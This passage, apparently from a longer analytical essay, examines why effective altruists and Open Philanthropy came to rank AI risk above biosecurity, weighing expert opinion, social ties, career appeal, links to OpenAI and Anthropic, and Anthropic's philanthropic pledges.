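After GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky began to meet more people who worked on machine learning. They told him their colleagues mostly took no interest in MIRI's concerns, or avoided them for fear of looking unserious. They did not report any well-developed reasons for dismissing the risk, which counted against his theory that the experts had a rebuttal they had not shared.

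*Superintelligence* provided a better test. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it was a clearer and more careful version of MIRI's case, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, public figures praised the book, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky read the criticisms and found none compelling. He saw no AI researcher use his own distinction between tools and agents.

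In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI, which two people attended for Open Philanthropy. Afterwards many researchers signed an open letter. Karnofsky thought the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but he concluded that he had been wrong to assume there were strong hidden counterarguments.

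Technical progress also undermined his 2012 position. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning produced systems whose inner workings were very hard to inspect, whereas he had expected programmers to be able to see how an AI reached its conclusions.

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that the risk was real and that he had misread the experts' silence. He decided that no academic field was responsible for the question, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He also concluded that, in general, he should be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsements as evidence against an idea, and should give more weight to arguments that attracted attention among effective altruists.

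### Biosecurity ranked first until AI overtook it

Conviction about AI did not immediately put it ahead of biosecurity. Open Philanthropy's own announcements show how the order changed:

| Date | Biosecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | First among the contenders in Alexander Berger's order | Third, behind research on geoengineering |
| March 2015 | Highest priority, with a search for a full-time specialist | In a second group with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms |
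| September 2015 | Search for a specialist continues | Priority raised after a first large grant |
| May 2016 | A major focus area, with at least $10 million in grants expected that year | Receives more senior staff time than any other focus area |

Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, noted that the American government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012 while foundations gave almost nothing, so a new donor might influence a great deal of public money. He was inclined to defer on AI to the majority of researchers, who did not seem worried. If Open Philanthropy did enter the field, he expected it to spend less there than on biosecurity or geoengineering. Karnofsky added a note that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. The two colleagues thus disagreed about how far to trust the experts, although they had the same investigation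 to draw on.

The March 2015 ranking came after the conference that Karnofsky found so persuasive. Open Philanthropy described biosecurity as the greatest danger on its list, with the possible exception of AI, and as the cause best suited to a specialist. AI was a tiny field by comparison. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk had just committed $10 million to AI risk research, and Open Philanthropy could not tell what would remain for others to fund.

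AI then gained priority partly because an opportunity to fund it appeared. The Future of Life Institute invited researchers to apply for Musk's money, and Open Philanthropy spent much of its time that year investigating the programme and recommended a grant of about $1.2 million. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) reports that Open Philanthropy then raised the priority of AI and considered hiring someone to work on it full time. It was still looking for a biosecurity specialist, but it already knew people who could help with AI, such as Daniel Dewey, who surveyed the field for it and had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

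In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority. He gave three reasons: the stakes were extraordinarily high, few people worked on the risks, and he had come to think that useful technical research was possible. He also saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would be developed within 20 years, defining it as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wrote that without this belief about timing, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but not such a high priority.

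### How much of the change was social

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether new friends had changed his mind. He wrote in his essay that a changing social circle had been a factor, "though a relatively minor one." He shared a house with Beckstead, who had much closer ties to the effective altruism community and had passed on some of its members' views. His other housemates were sympathetic to the movement but not deeply involved. He had a fair amount of professional contact with other people in it, but little social contact.

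This answer applies better to the people Karnofsky lived and socialised with than to the people who advised him. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) based his forecast largely on long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described all three as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky warned that they were early in their careers and did not represent AI researchers in general, but he considered them at the forefront of the field. They and three other young researchers had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI. None of the problems clearly required many major breakthroughs, and the group's combined estimates supported the 10% figure.

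A survey of leading AI researchers by Bostrom and Vincent Müller produced a similar forecast. Asked by what year there would be a 10% chance that machines could do most human jobs, the researchers gave a median answer of 2024 and a mean of 2034. Karnofsky suspected that they had guessed hastily, and he put much more weight on his discussions with his friends. The survey makes it less likely that his friends led him to an eccentric forecast. But the forecast, which he had called important to AI's high priority, still rested mainly on the judgement of people from his own social network.

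Karnofsky acknowledged that effective altruists and his closest advisers might form an "echo chamber" that reinforced his views. To guard against this, Open Philanthropy asked to speak with 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, and tried especially to reach sceptics. It held 25 conversations, about three-quarters of them with academics or senior researchers at private laboratories. Most of the researchers were broadly supportive, and Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. But few of them had thought about the question for long, and several prominent people he suspected were sceptical declined to talk. The conversations showed that most specialists did not find his views absurd, but not that they had examined and accepted them.

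Karnofsky also writes in his essay that he came to respect effective altruists partly because he concluded that they had been right about AI early on. That respect then made him more willing to believe that they had thought their arguments through, including those about AI. To the extent that his trust in the community rested on its record on AI, it was not independent evidence that the community was right about AI.

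Karnofsky had other reasons to trust the effective altruism community, including its interest in biosecurity. Between 2013 and 2015 Open Philanthropy assessed possible causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky wrote that most of the causes that excited effective altruists had turned out to be "outstanding by these criteria", and named farm animal welfare, biosecurity and AI. This raised his opinion of the community's judgement. The assessment was only partly independent of the community, because most of the people Berger could find who compared global risks were connected to effective altruism.

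Still, Karnofsky does not seem to have simply absorbed his friends' opinions. He knew the argument for eight years before he accepted it, publicly attacked its main advocates, and changed his mind after events contradicted a prediction he would have made with confidence. If he had merely been following his friends, he would probably have accepted the argument sooner. Moving to San Francisco and meeting AI researchers also gave him information that he could not easily have found elsewhere. It is unclear from his essays whether different friends would have led him to a different forecast.

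### What each account predicts about biosecurity

Leaders' endorsements cannot explain why AI pulled ahead of biosecurity, because both causes received them. Bostrom had warned about engineered pathogens, Ord wanted more people to work on them, Berger had put biosecurity first, and Karnofsky called it outstanding. If later members simply adopted their leaders' views, biosecurity should have prospered along with AI. To some extent it did, since by 2024 most members rated it at or near the top.

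Inheritance explains more if members also absorbed the strength of their leaders' preference for AI. Ord thought the risk from AI was two to four times as large as the biological risk, and Karnofsky gave AI more of his senior colleagues' time than biosecurity. Members who followed them would put AI first and biosecurity not far behind, which is close to what the 2024 survey found. They would not obviously choose a budget that gave AI more than five times as much as biosecurity, especially if they had listened to Ord's advice about neglect.

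If leaders were instead following the evidence, their ranking of the causes should have changed as they learned more, and between 2014 and 2016 it did. Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity above AI while it was unsure whether experts had good reasons to dismiss AI risk. It reversed the order after AI advanced quickly and the expected rebuttal did not appear. Biosecurity did not look any worse in absolute terms. When Karnofsky considered which other developments might transform the world within 20 years, he thought few were much more likely than transformative AI, and he named pandemics as the major exception.

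The same reasoning implies that evidence of greater danger from pandemics should have helped biosecurity. After COVID-19 it did help in members' ratings, but for several years it did not help in Open Philanthropy's spending. This counts against an account based on evidence alone but doesn't refute it, because a pandemic also brings in governments and other donors, which makes the cause less neglected.

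Social influence may have favoured AI because the two fields differed in who could claim to be an expert. For biosecurity, Open Philanthropy looked for a specialist from an established profession who could correct its own judgement. For AI, Karnofsky had decided that no such profession existed, so he relied on friends and on a community that already took the risk seriously. The views of a small circle have more influence when few outsiders can contradict them. This would fit the 2024 survey, in which people who deferred more to mainstream experts tended to rate AI lower. The circle may still have been right, since by Karnofsky's account most outsiders had not looked into the question.

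Neither the founders' convictions nor Karnofsky's conversion led quickly to a large difference in spending. The "bet" on AI that he announced in 2016 consisted mainly of staff time, and he warned that large grants might be a long way off.

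## The intellectual appeal of machine learning

Before Open Philanthropy could make large grants for AI safety, it needed people who wanted to do the work. Critics suspect that effective altruists chose this work partly because people trained in computing, mathematics and philosophy prefer a problem that rewards their skills, and then convince themselves that it is the world's most important one. Preventing an engineered pandemic calls for different skills, so the same bias would work against biosecurity.

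### Matthews's article and the replies

The journalist Dylan Matthews made this charge in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), after attending an effective altruism conference on Google's campus in California. He praised the movement for bringing evidence into philanthropy and taking factory farming seriously. But he found it very white, very male and dominated by people from the tech industry, and thought its ideas increasingly reflected "the class position and interests" of its members. At the risk of overgeneralising, he wrote, "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that the world most needs more computer science. Several attendees told him global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews reversed his view of AI risk in 2026, but others still make the argument.

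Matthews also objected to the arithmetic behind the remark about poverty. Bostrom had estimated that 10⁵² people could live in the future. If a $1,000 donation to MIRI lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, it would save 10³⁵ lives on average, but if the effect were small enough, it would save almost nobody. Matthews did not believe anyone could tell which figure was right. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints a passage in which he added that such logic could defend almost anything.

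Scott Alexander replied mainly to this second objection in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He read the smaller of Matthews's two figures as 10⁻⁶⁶ and compared it with a chain of coincidences. A researcher about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence is lifted into the air by a tornado and struck by a meteorite, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A presidential election also ends in a tie, and the researcher wins the lottery for the second week running. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times the chance Matthews had given the donation. He added that people who worry about AI seldom rely on such tiny probabilities.

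Alexander pointed out that the same calculation supports preventing asteroid strikes. This dispute therefore cannot explain a preference for AI. He answered the complaint about the movement's demographics only by saying that it could also apply to animal welfare, a cause Matthews supported.

Ryan Carey, a member of the movement, answered the social criticism more directly in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. He wrote that people who work on the problem "can't win" because critics call them uninformed if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are. Yudkowsky had switched from building AI to working on its safety, Bostrom was a philosopher, and Stuart Russell was already a professor of AI when he began to take the danger seriously.

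Rob Wiblin, who later presented the 80,000 Hours podcast, disputed the history in *No, CS majors didn’t delude themselves*. He wrote in December 2015 that the first people to worry about AI were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, while computer scientists were relatively resistant. He himself had been studying genetics and economics. Nearly all the worried people he knew had first thought they could use their skills well against poverty or factory farming, so they did not need AI to feel useful. Many became despondent because they saw no clear solution and did not think they were qualified to look for one.

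These are a participant's recollections, but they agree with Karnofsky's difficulty in finding experts who endorsed MIRI. They count against the literal claim about computer science majors. A commenter suggested that Matthews should have written "math and philosophy" instead. With that change, much of his argument would hold, because MIRI's research at the time was largely mathematical and included decision theory, the study of rational choice. Wiblin's point about despair is weaker, since people can find a problem both frightening and absorbing.

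Wiblin also argued that the charge would fail even if Matthews had the history right. Nobody would find a warning about AI more convincing if it came from chefs and musicians, and the first people to warn about nuclear weapons were probably close to physics research. This is a good reason not to dismiss specialists, but it doesn't explain which specialists a movement listens to. Biologists also warn about pathogens, but a community with many programmers and few virologists will hear more about the dangers of AI, even if every warning is sincere and well informed.

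### What the work involves

Carey described several kinds of work on AI risk, including forecasting, talking to politicians and technical research. Russell, for instance, wanted more research on how a machine could infer people's goals from their behaviour, and MIRI had produced theoretical results about cooperation and decision-making. Theoretical problems like MIRI's need little equipment, and someone who solves part of one can publish the answer for others to build on. AI companies later offered high salaries, and sometimes shares, to people with related skills.

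Biosecurity also involves hard science, but the programme that Coefficient Giving now favours looks more like engineering and logistics. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs it, explained its "four pillars" plan to 80,000 Hours in 2025. One pillar is protective equipment. *The Four Pillars*, a forum post from the same year, compares masks and respirators by price and protection against pathogens. A reusable half-face respirator costs $20 to $80 and gives roughly ten times the protection of a disposable N95 mask. Over six months, it costs 10 to 50 cents per person per day, no more than disposable masks. Powered respirators protect even better but cost $5 to $15 a day. These comparisons resemble GiveWell's early work on health charities, and they would probably disappoint someone who hoped to study the nature of intelligence.

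Essential workers need enough equipment to keep distributing food during a severe pandemic, according to *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a forum post urging more people to work on biosecurity.

People who argue for biosecurity projects often cannot describe the threat in detail, because the details could help an attacker. Specialists call such knowledge an information hazard. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* calculates that powered respirators for just 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, even at a low price of $500 each, and would last only about five years. A funder would want strong reasons to spend that much, but a precise account of the pathogens that might justify it could be an information hazard. According to *Talking with a biosecurity professional*, notes from a conversation with someone in the field, much of what specialists know is unpublished,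 and newcomers have to learn it by talking to them.

A talented outsider can read AI safety papers at home and look for mistakes, but secrecy makes this harder in biosecurity. The secrecy has a good reason and is not itself a social bias, but it affects who joins the field. Claire Zabel presented Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work in *Biosecurity as an EA Cause Area* (2017). She thought effective altruists had known about biosecurity for a while but had not explored it as deeply as AI.

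In *Ajeya's quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra suggests that some generalists should leave AI for biosecurity. Cotra, a colleague of Snyder-Beattie, believes AI poses by far the greater risk but considers biosecurity more neglected. She also thinks biosecurity offers practical problems where people can soon tell whether they are making progress, and that these would suit mechanical engineers, materials scientists and physicists. In AI, she says, people who don't do technical research often end up in communications and politics and struggle to know whether they are helping. If she is right, the intellectual appeal of AI should be strongest for people who can do the research, and much weaker for managers and writers.

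### What members studied

Survey data suggest that many effective altruists have these skills. Computer science, mathematics and philosophy were the most common subjects of study in the 2018 EA Survey, according to Rethink Priorities' *Community demographics and characteristics*. Rethink Charity found that computer science and mathematics were again the most common in 2019, with economics third and philosophy fifth. Respondents could name more than one subject, and most had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

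*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) examined a narrower group, chosen by Open Philanthropy because they were doing longtermist work or were interested in it. Of these, 68% had studied a scientific or technical subject, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates. The comparison is rough, because Rose found the Harvard figure in a ten-minute search and the 68% includes people who took up such a subject only at graduate level. The category also includes biology, so a high total does not by itself suggest a tilt towards AI, and the popularity of computer science is better evidence.

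But neither Rethink Charity nor Rose reports whether members who studied computing favour AI more than members who studied biology. Even if the computing graduates do, their interest in AI may have come first. A commenter on Carey's reply had noticed people moving into computer science because they were worried about AI. In 2019, 45% of the respondents who had studied computer science had joined the movement since 2017, when AI was already one of its prominent causes, so AI may have attracted some of them. A survey asking people why they chose AI or biosecurity would help settle this, but none seems to exist.

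### Interviews about AI safety

The nearest substitute is a set of interviews used in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025). The paper combines three projects that began separately, on neglected tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells and the history of transhumanism. For the transhumanism project, Taillandier interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism between 2016 and 2021, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London. Another 15 interviews dealt with AI safety. The three researchers looked for common themes across their material. They did not count how many people gave each reason for their choices, and biosecurity was not one of their cases.

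One graduate student in computer science said that he had at first rejected the movement's arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much the existence and welfare of future people matter. His training therefore put him off the cause at first, whereas Matthews's view implies that it should have attracted him. Still, his skills may explain why he chose AI, since the moral argument that persuaded him applies equally to pandemics and can explain only why he chose to work on an existential risk.

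A computer science professor who had stayed away from AI safety said that "maybe if I were a better person" he would spend more time on it, but he expected to lose his funding and support fewer students. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that, for people who did choose AI safety, its expected moral value outweighed its material and symbolic disadvantages. This is nearly the opposite of choosing a field for its glamour. However, people may be more willing to tell an interviewer about their moral reasons than about enjoying the work or wanting status.

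The study also shows that effective altruists will support work with little intellectual novelty. They mostly fought tropical diseases by paying for more of the existing treatments, which one interviewee compared to running a "supply line". But it is easier to pay for a dull task than to make a career of it, so the appeal of the work should influence people choosing a job more than people choosing a charity.

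### When AI safety became attractive

Before about 2015, AI safety carried a professional stigma, as Karnofsky learned from machine-learning researchers. Days after Matthews's article appeared, Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and early member of the movement, defended its range of causes in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015). He imagined how the movement looked to an outsider who saw people trying to prevent "death-by-evil-robots".

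The stigma persisted after that year. The professor who feared for his funding gave his interview in 2016 or later. Kaufman recalls in *Trying to Do More Good* (2024) that he spent two months in 2017 asking people why they disagreed about AI risk. Researchers he knew, including some at Google Brain and DeepMind, thought the concerns were science fiction.

A desire for professional prestige cannot explain why the first effective altruists took up AI, since it would have discouraged them. Fascination with the subject might explain it, because people can enjoy a puzzle that their colleagues ridicule, but fascination alone did not persuade Karnofsky.

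Prestige and pay fit the later growth better, because they increased as deep learning succeeded and the large gap between the AI and biosecurity budgets opened after 2019. But the advances that made the field glamorous also made powerful AI seem closer, so people who followed the evidence would have moved into AI at about the same time as people who followed the glamour. Comparing members who could do machine-learning research with members who could not could help distinguish these motives. If both groups came to favour AI equally, the attraction of the research would be a poor explanation.

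### People who considered both fields

Kaufman also looked briefly at biological risk in 2017. He found people's vulnerability to pandemics worrying but saw no work that suited his skills, so he returned to Google and gave away half of his income. In 2022 a friend at 80,000 Hours suggested biosecurity, and by then some projects needed programmers. Kaufman joined the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which searches wastewater for signs of an engineered virus that could infect many people before anyone fell seriously ill. The usual tests detect only pathogens chosen in advance. Genetic sequencing records fragments from everything in the sample, which software can then search for something unexpected.

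Kaufman was worried about pandemics both times, but he did not find a job he could do until 2022. Other programmers may have taken biosecurity seriously without seeing work in it that they could do, which would help explain why many members rate it near the top but few put it first. Choosing a career this way can be reasonable, since a good programmer might prevent more harm by working on AI even if the two dangers were equally grave. But the choice leads to bias if people then judge AI to be the greater danger because they work on it.

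*AIxBio looks pretty bad* admits more directly to a suspicion that too many people have moved into AI because it is the technological frontier, helps their careers and has higher status. A commenter thought people had chosen AI because fear of spreading dangerous information had left few routes into biosecurity, and because the case for pandemics as an extinction risk was less compelling. The writer agreed with much of this but thought that social effects, better pay and "AI being really cool and interesting and fast-moving" probably mattered more than the strength of the extinction argument, as they had in the writer's own choices. Even so, the writer thought the largest cause was probably biosecurity's failure to develop talent and publicise itself.

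The same post describes a field that has a plan and available funding but too few people who can run a large project on their own. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* also asks for founders and organisers, and stresses that they need no background in biology. If such people prefer AI, funders will find more projects to support there and fewer in biosecurity, even if those funders consider both causes equally urgent. The appeal of machine learning could therefore widen the gap in grants as well as in careers.

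Unlike the movement's transhumanist origins, the intellectual appeal of machine learning favours AI over biosecurity in particular. The direct evidence that it has done so is thin, consisting mainly of one forum writer's account of their own motives. Kaufman investigated both fields and still ended up in biosecurity.

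## Closeness to AI companies

Effective altruists who took up machine learning often found jobs at the companies building the most advanced systems. Others funded these companies, lived with their researchers or married their executives. Critics suspect that these ties made AI seem more important to effective altruists than it is. If effective altruists have weaker ties to the biotechnology industry, the difference could explain why they prefer AI to biosecurity in particular.

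### Housemates, spouses and colleagues

In March 2017 Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy, shared a house in the San Francisco Bay Area with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Both men were researchers at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed these relationships when it explained why it had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

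In 2021 the Amodeis and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites several former employees who said the group doubted that OpenAI's leaders took safety seriously or could be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said Dario Amodei had also clashed with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from AI safety, and many were effective altruists.

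Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* lists more connections. Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann wrote in 2019 about why he came to identify as an effective altruist. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, also co-founders, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, as has Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character and was once married to William MacAskill. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's Superintelligence Labs combined. But the Amodeis have publicly distanced themselves from the movement, and 30 people are a small share of Anthropic's workforce, which passed 5,000 later that year.

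Karnofsky has since married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In January 2025 he joined the company's technical staff to work on safety strategy (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He then led the rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Anthropic published the new version in February 2026. He has said he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

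### The grant to OpenAI

OpenAI was still a non-profit when it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership instead. It would give $10 million a year for three years towards OpenAI's general costs, and Karnofsky would join the board. He and another director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit about once a week.

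Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through its partnership with OpenAI than through the money. If transformative AI arrived within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only worked on reducing the risks. It hoped the partnership would help it encourage safety research, get to know leading researchers and learn which precautions were most likely to help. It also counted existing relationships between the two staffs as an advantage, because they would make communication easier.

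Those relationships also created a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had chosen OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable partners largely on the advice of its technical advisers, two of whom, Amodei and Christiano, worked for OpenAI. It did not say whether those two had advised on the choice, but they had a stake in it. However, Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, and it disclosed the relationships itself.

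Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is weak evidence that friendship put AI ahead of biosecurity, even though it was as large as Coefficient Giving's entire biosecurity spending in 2024. Open Philanthropy had made AI a major priority a year before the grant, so it only had to decide which AI organisations to support. Without friends at OpenAI, it might have given the money to another AI group. In 2019, while the grant was still running, funders across the movement spent about as much on biosecurity as on AI safety.

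### Interest, exposure and information

Closeness to AI companies could affect how people rank causes in three ways. People who work for such a company, own its shares or are married to an employee have an interest in believing that AI matters. Someone who hears about AI every evening may overrate it because it comes to mind easily, even with nothing to gain. But a researcher's housemate may learn that a new method works months before the public does. Interest and exposure support the critics, because both could raise AI's ranking however dangerous it was, while early information supports the defenders, because it gives people better grounds for their ranking.

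One dinner conversation could involve all three. But in 2017 the financial interest was probably small. OpenAI was a non-profit, so Karnofsky's housemates owned no shares in it, although their careers and reputations depended on the field.

Even donors with a large financial interest in AI would not find every worry about it attractive. Shareholders gain when people expect AI to be powerful, but they may lose if governments decide it is too dangerous to build. Such donors would be tempted to fund technical research and safety tests, which allow development to continue, and to avoid groups that want to stop it. One forum commenter quoted by Transformer predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them." Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, says that MIRI and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, are unlikely to receive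 much of Anthropic's money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests." She has a stake in the dispute, and a funder could have other reasons to reject her group.

This kind of bias would mainly affect which AI projects get funded. It gives donors no reason to neglect biosecurity, because buying respirators or searching wastewater for new viruses does not threaten an AI company's profits. A donor worried about Anthropic's share price might even be more comfortable funding biosecurity than some AI safety work.

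People who have turned against Anthropic also count against an explanation based on money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety. On the day the company listed on the stock market, he joined more than 100 people outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones. If Coxon had feared AI only because it paid well, he would have had little reason to keep campaigning after he quit. But protesters are a selected group, since anyone whom money had persuaded to keep quiet would have stayed away. Their dissent also doesn't rule out an explanation based on exposure, because many of them had spent years among people who thought constantly about AI.

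Exposure and information are especially hard to separate. In a 2014 conversation with MIRI, Holden Karnofsky said he could see how to do good in Africa but not in the far future. He later turned to AI. In Patel's interview *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, he attributed more than half of the change to having "just kept at it" and gradually learned which risks were credible and what people could do about them. He attributed most of the rest to progress in deep learning.

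That progress was real information, but Karnofsky had also spent years thinking about the idea of living in humanity's most important century, which he originally found "crazy and suspicious". Those years may have shown him that he was wrong, or the idea may have come to seem normal because he heard it so often. Comparing him with an equally careful person who had spent those years studying pandemics would help show which explanation is right.

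Surveys could separate the effects of exposure to AI researchers and better information more systematically. If exposure matters, effective altruists who live among AI researchers should give AI higher priority than equally well-informed members elsewhere. If those who live among researchers have better information, they should forecast technical progress more accurately than other members. No one seems to have made either comparison.

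### Which came first

The concern about AI is older than the AI companies. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that MIRI switched in 2005 from speeding up the arrival of general AI to countering its dangers. DeepMind, the first company whose stated mission was to build general AI, was founded in 2010, followed by OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The companies' wealth therefore cannot explain why the first people in the community became worried.

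The community helped some of the companies get started. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to MIRI's main donor, Peter Thiel, who became their first investor. At Anthropic, too, concern about safety came before the company, and an interest in effective giving may go back even further. In 2025, co-founder Jared Kaplan recalled a car journey long before, when he and Dario Amodei were both doctoral students and discussed how to find the charities that do the most good. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) retells the story, which is about philanthropy and doesn't mention AI risk.

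Ordinary members' opinions also began to shift too early for Anthropic's wealth to be the cause. AI's average rating in the EA Survey had been rising for six years when the company was founded, and AI ranked above biosecurity by 2019.

Friendship is harder to rule out than financial interest as an influence on Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to make AI a major priority. Financial ties to AI companies became important only later, but Karnofsky already considered Amodei a close friend, and Open Philanthropy relied partly on Amodei's forecasts.

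Money could still have strengthened the preference afterwards. AI companies hire people who care about AI safety, and some of those people donate to non-profits that train and employ others. Newcomers then see more jobs, events and donors connected with AI than with pandemics, and may conclude that AI matters more. The gap between the two causes' budgets widened while Anthropic was growing, which is consistent with this feedback but also with funders responding to rapid progress in AI.

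Coefficient Giving's recent decisions provide a partial test. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. To avoid profiting personally, he and Cari Tuna transferred their stake in 2025 to a non-profit they have not named. That removes one motive for favouring Anthropic, although the non-profit will presumably have more to give away if the company does well. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety still more than doubled that year. By then Karnofsky was at Anthropic, and Alexander Berger was running Coefficient Giving. The increase did not depend on having the person with the closest ties to Anthropic in charge, though Berger inherited an AI programme Karnofsky had built.

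Effective altruists may also have increased the danger from AI. If their introductions, grants and recruits helped AI companies grow faster, powerful AI may arrive sooner. They would share some of the responsibility for that, but their ranking of AI above biosecurity would be no less accurate, because AI would deserve a higher priority.

### Where Anthropic's money may go

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March, Transformer estimated that the pledges would be worth about $38 billion if the company went public at its valuation at the time, $380 billion. Pollard estimates that they were worth $112 billion at the offering price, about 14 times as much as Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. The share price has risen and fallen sharply since the listing, so the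 value of the pledges has too.

Two other sources of money could also be large. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, and it works with providers of donor-advised funds, accounts that let people give shares to charity now and choose the recipients later. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that the financial figures Anthropic gave prospective investors already included a non-cash expense for charitable giving. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also describes plans for a fund of the company's own. Anthropic's board can enlarge this fund's stake by another 2% of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by half.

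| Source of money | Size | Causes mentioned so far |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at the offering price | No published plan, though at least one founder is expected to give to an American savings scheme for children |
| Employees' shares | Unknown, with most locked until spring 2027 | Observers expect gifts to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and political campaigns |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, or $75 billion at the offering price | Help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts is the main example |

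No one has published a figure for how much of this money biosecurity will receive. Transformer discusses AI safety groups, political campaigns and GiveWell's recommended health charities as likely recipients. The charities that told Pollard they were preparing for donations include GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare. In *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*, Woo also expects AI researchers' ties to effective altruism to benefit causes that most philanthropists overlook. Money made from AI may therefore go to many causes besides AI safety.

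Biosecurity groups are nevertheless well placed to seek some of the money from Anthropic. Jeff Kaufman, the programmer who left Google for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now directs SecureBio's work on detecting pathogens. In December 2025 he helped start the discussion among effective altruists about what that money would mean. He reasoned that if much larger donors were about to start giving, small donors could do more good by giving first.

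Even a small part of the founders' pledges would greatly increase funding for either field. If the founders spread $112 billion evenly over 20 years and gave a tenth to AI safety, that would be $560 million a year, well above Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2025. The same amount for biosecurity would be more than eight times what Coefficient Giving spent on biosecurity that year. The listing could widen the gap between the two causes or close it, depending on the choices of a few hundred people, many of whom work on AI every day. Their exposure to AI may matter most in those choices, since busy donors tend to support problems they already know.

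They may also give much less than they have promised. The pledges are not legally binding, and critics of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise made by many billionaires, say most of its signatories have yet to keep their word (Fortune, 2026). David Callahan, founder of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy, but he expects Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually.

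Donations to AI safety raise a further problem, because some recipients assess Anthropic's safety claims. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of money for groups that might review the company. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from companies. Assessors who depended on Anthropic's staff might become reluctant to criticise the company, which could make it harder to discover whether its work is safe. They would still have no reason to play down AI in general, so their dependence would not lower AI's place among the movement's causes.

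### The missing biotechnology counterpart

Effective altruism had no ties to a biotechnology company comparable to its ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which they intended to be a safer rival. Anthropic hired effective altruists, and its founders became very rich and pledged to give away most of their wealth.

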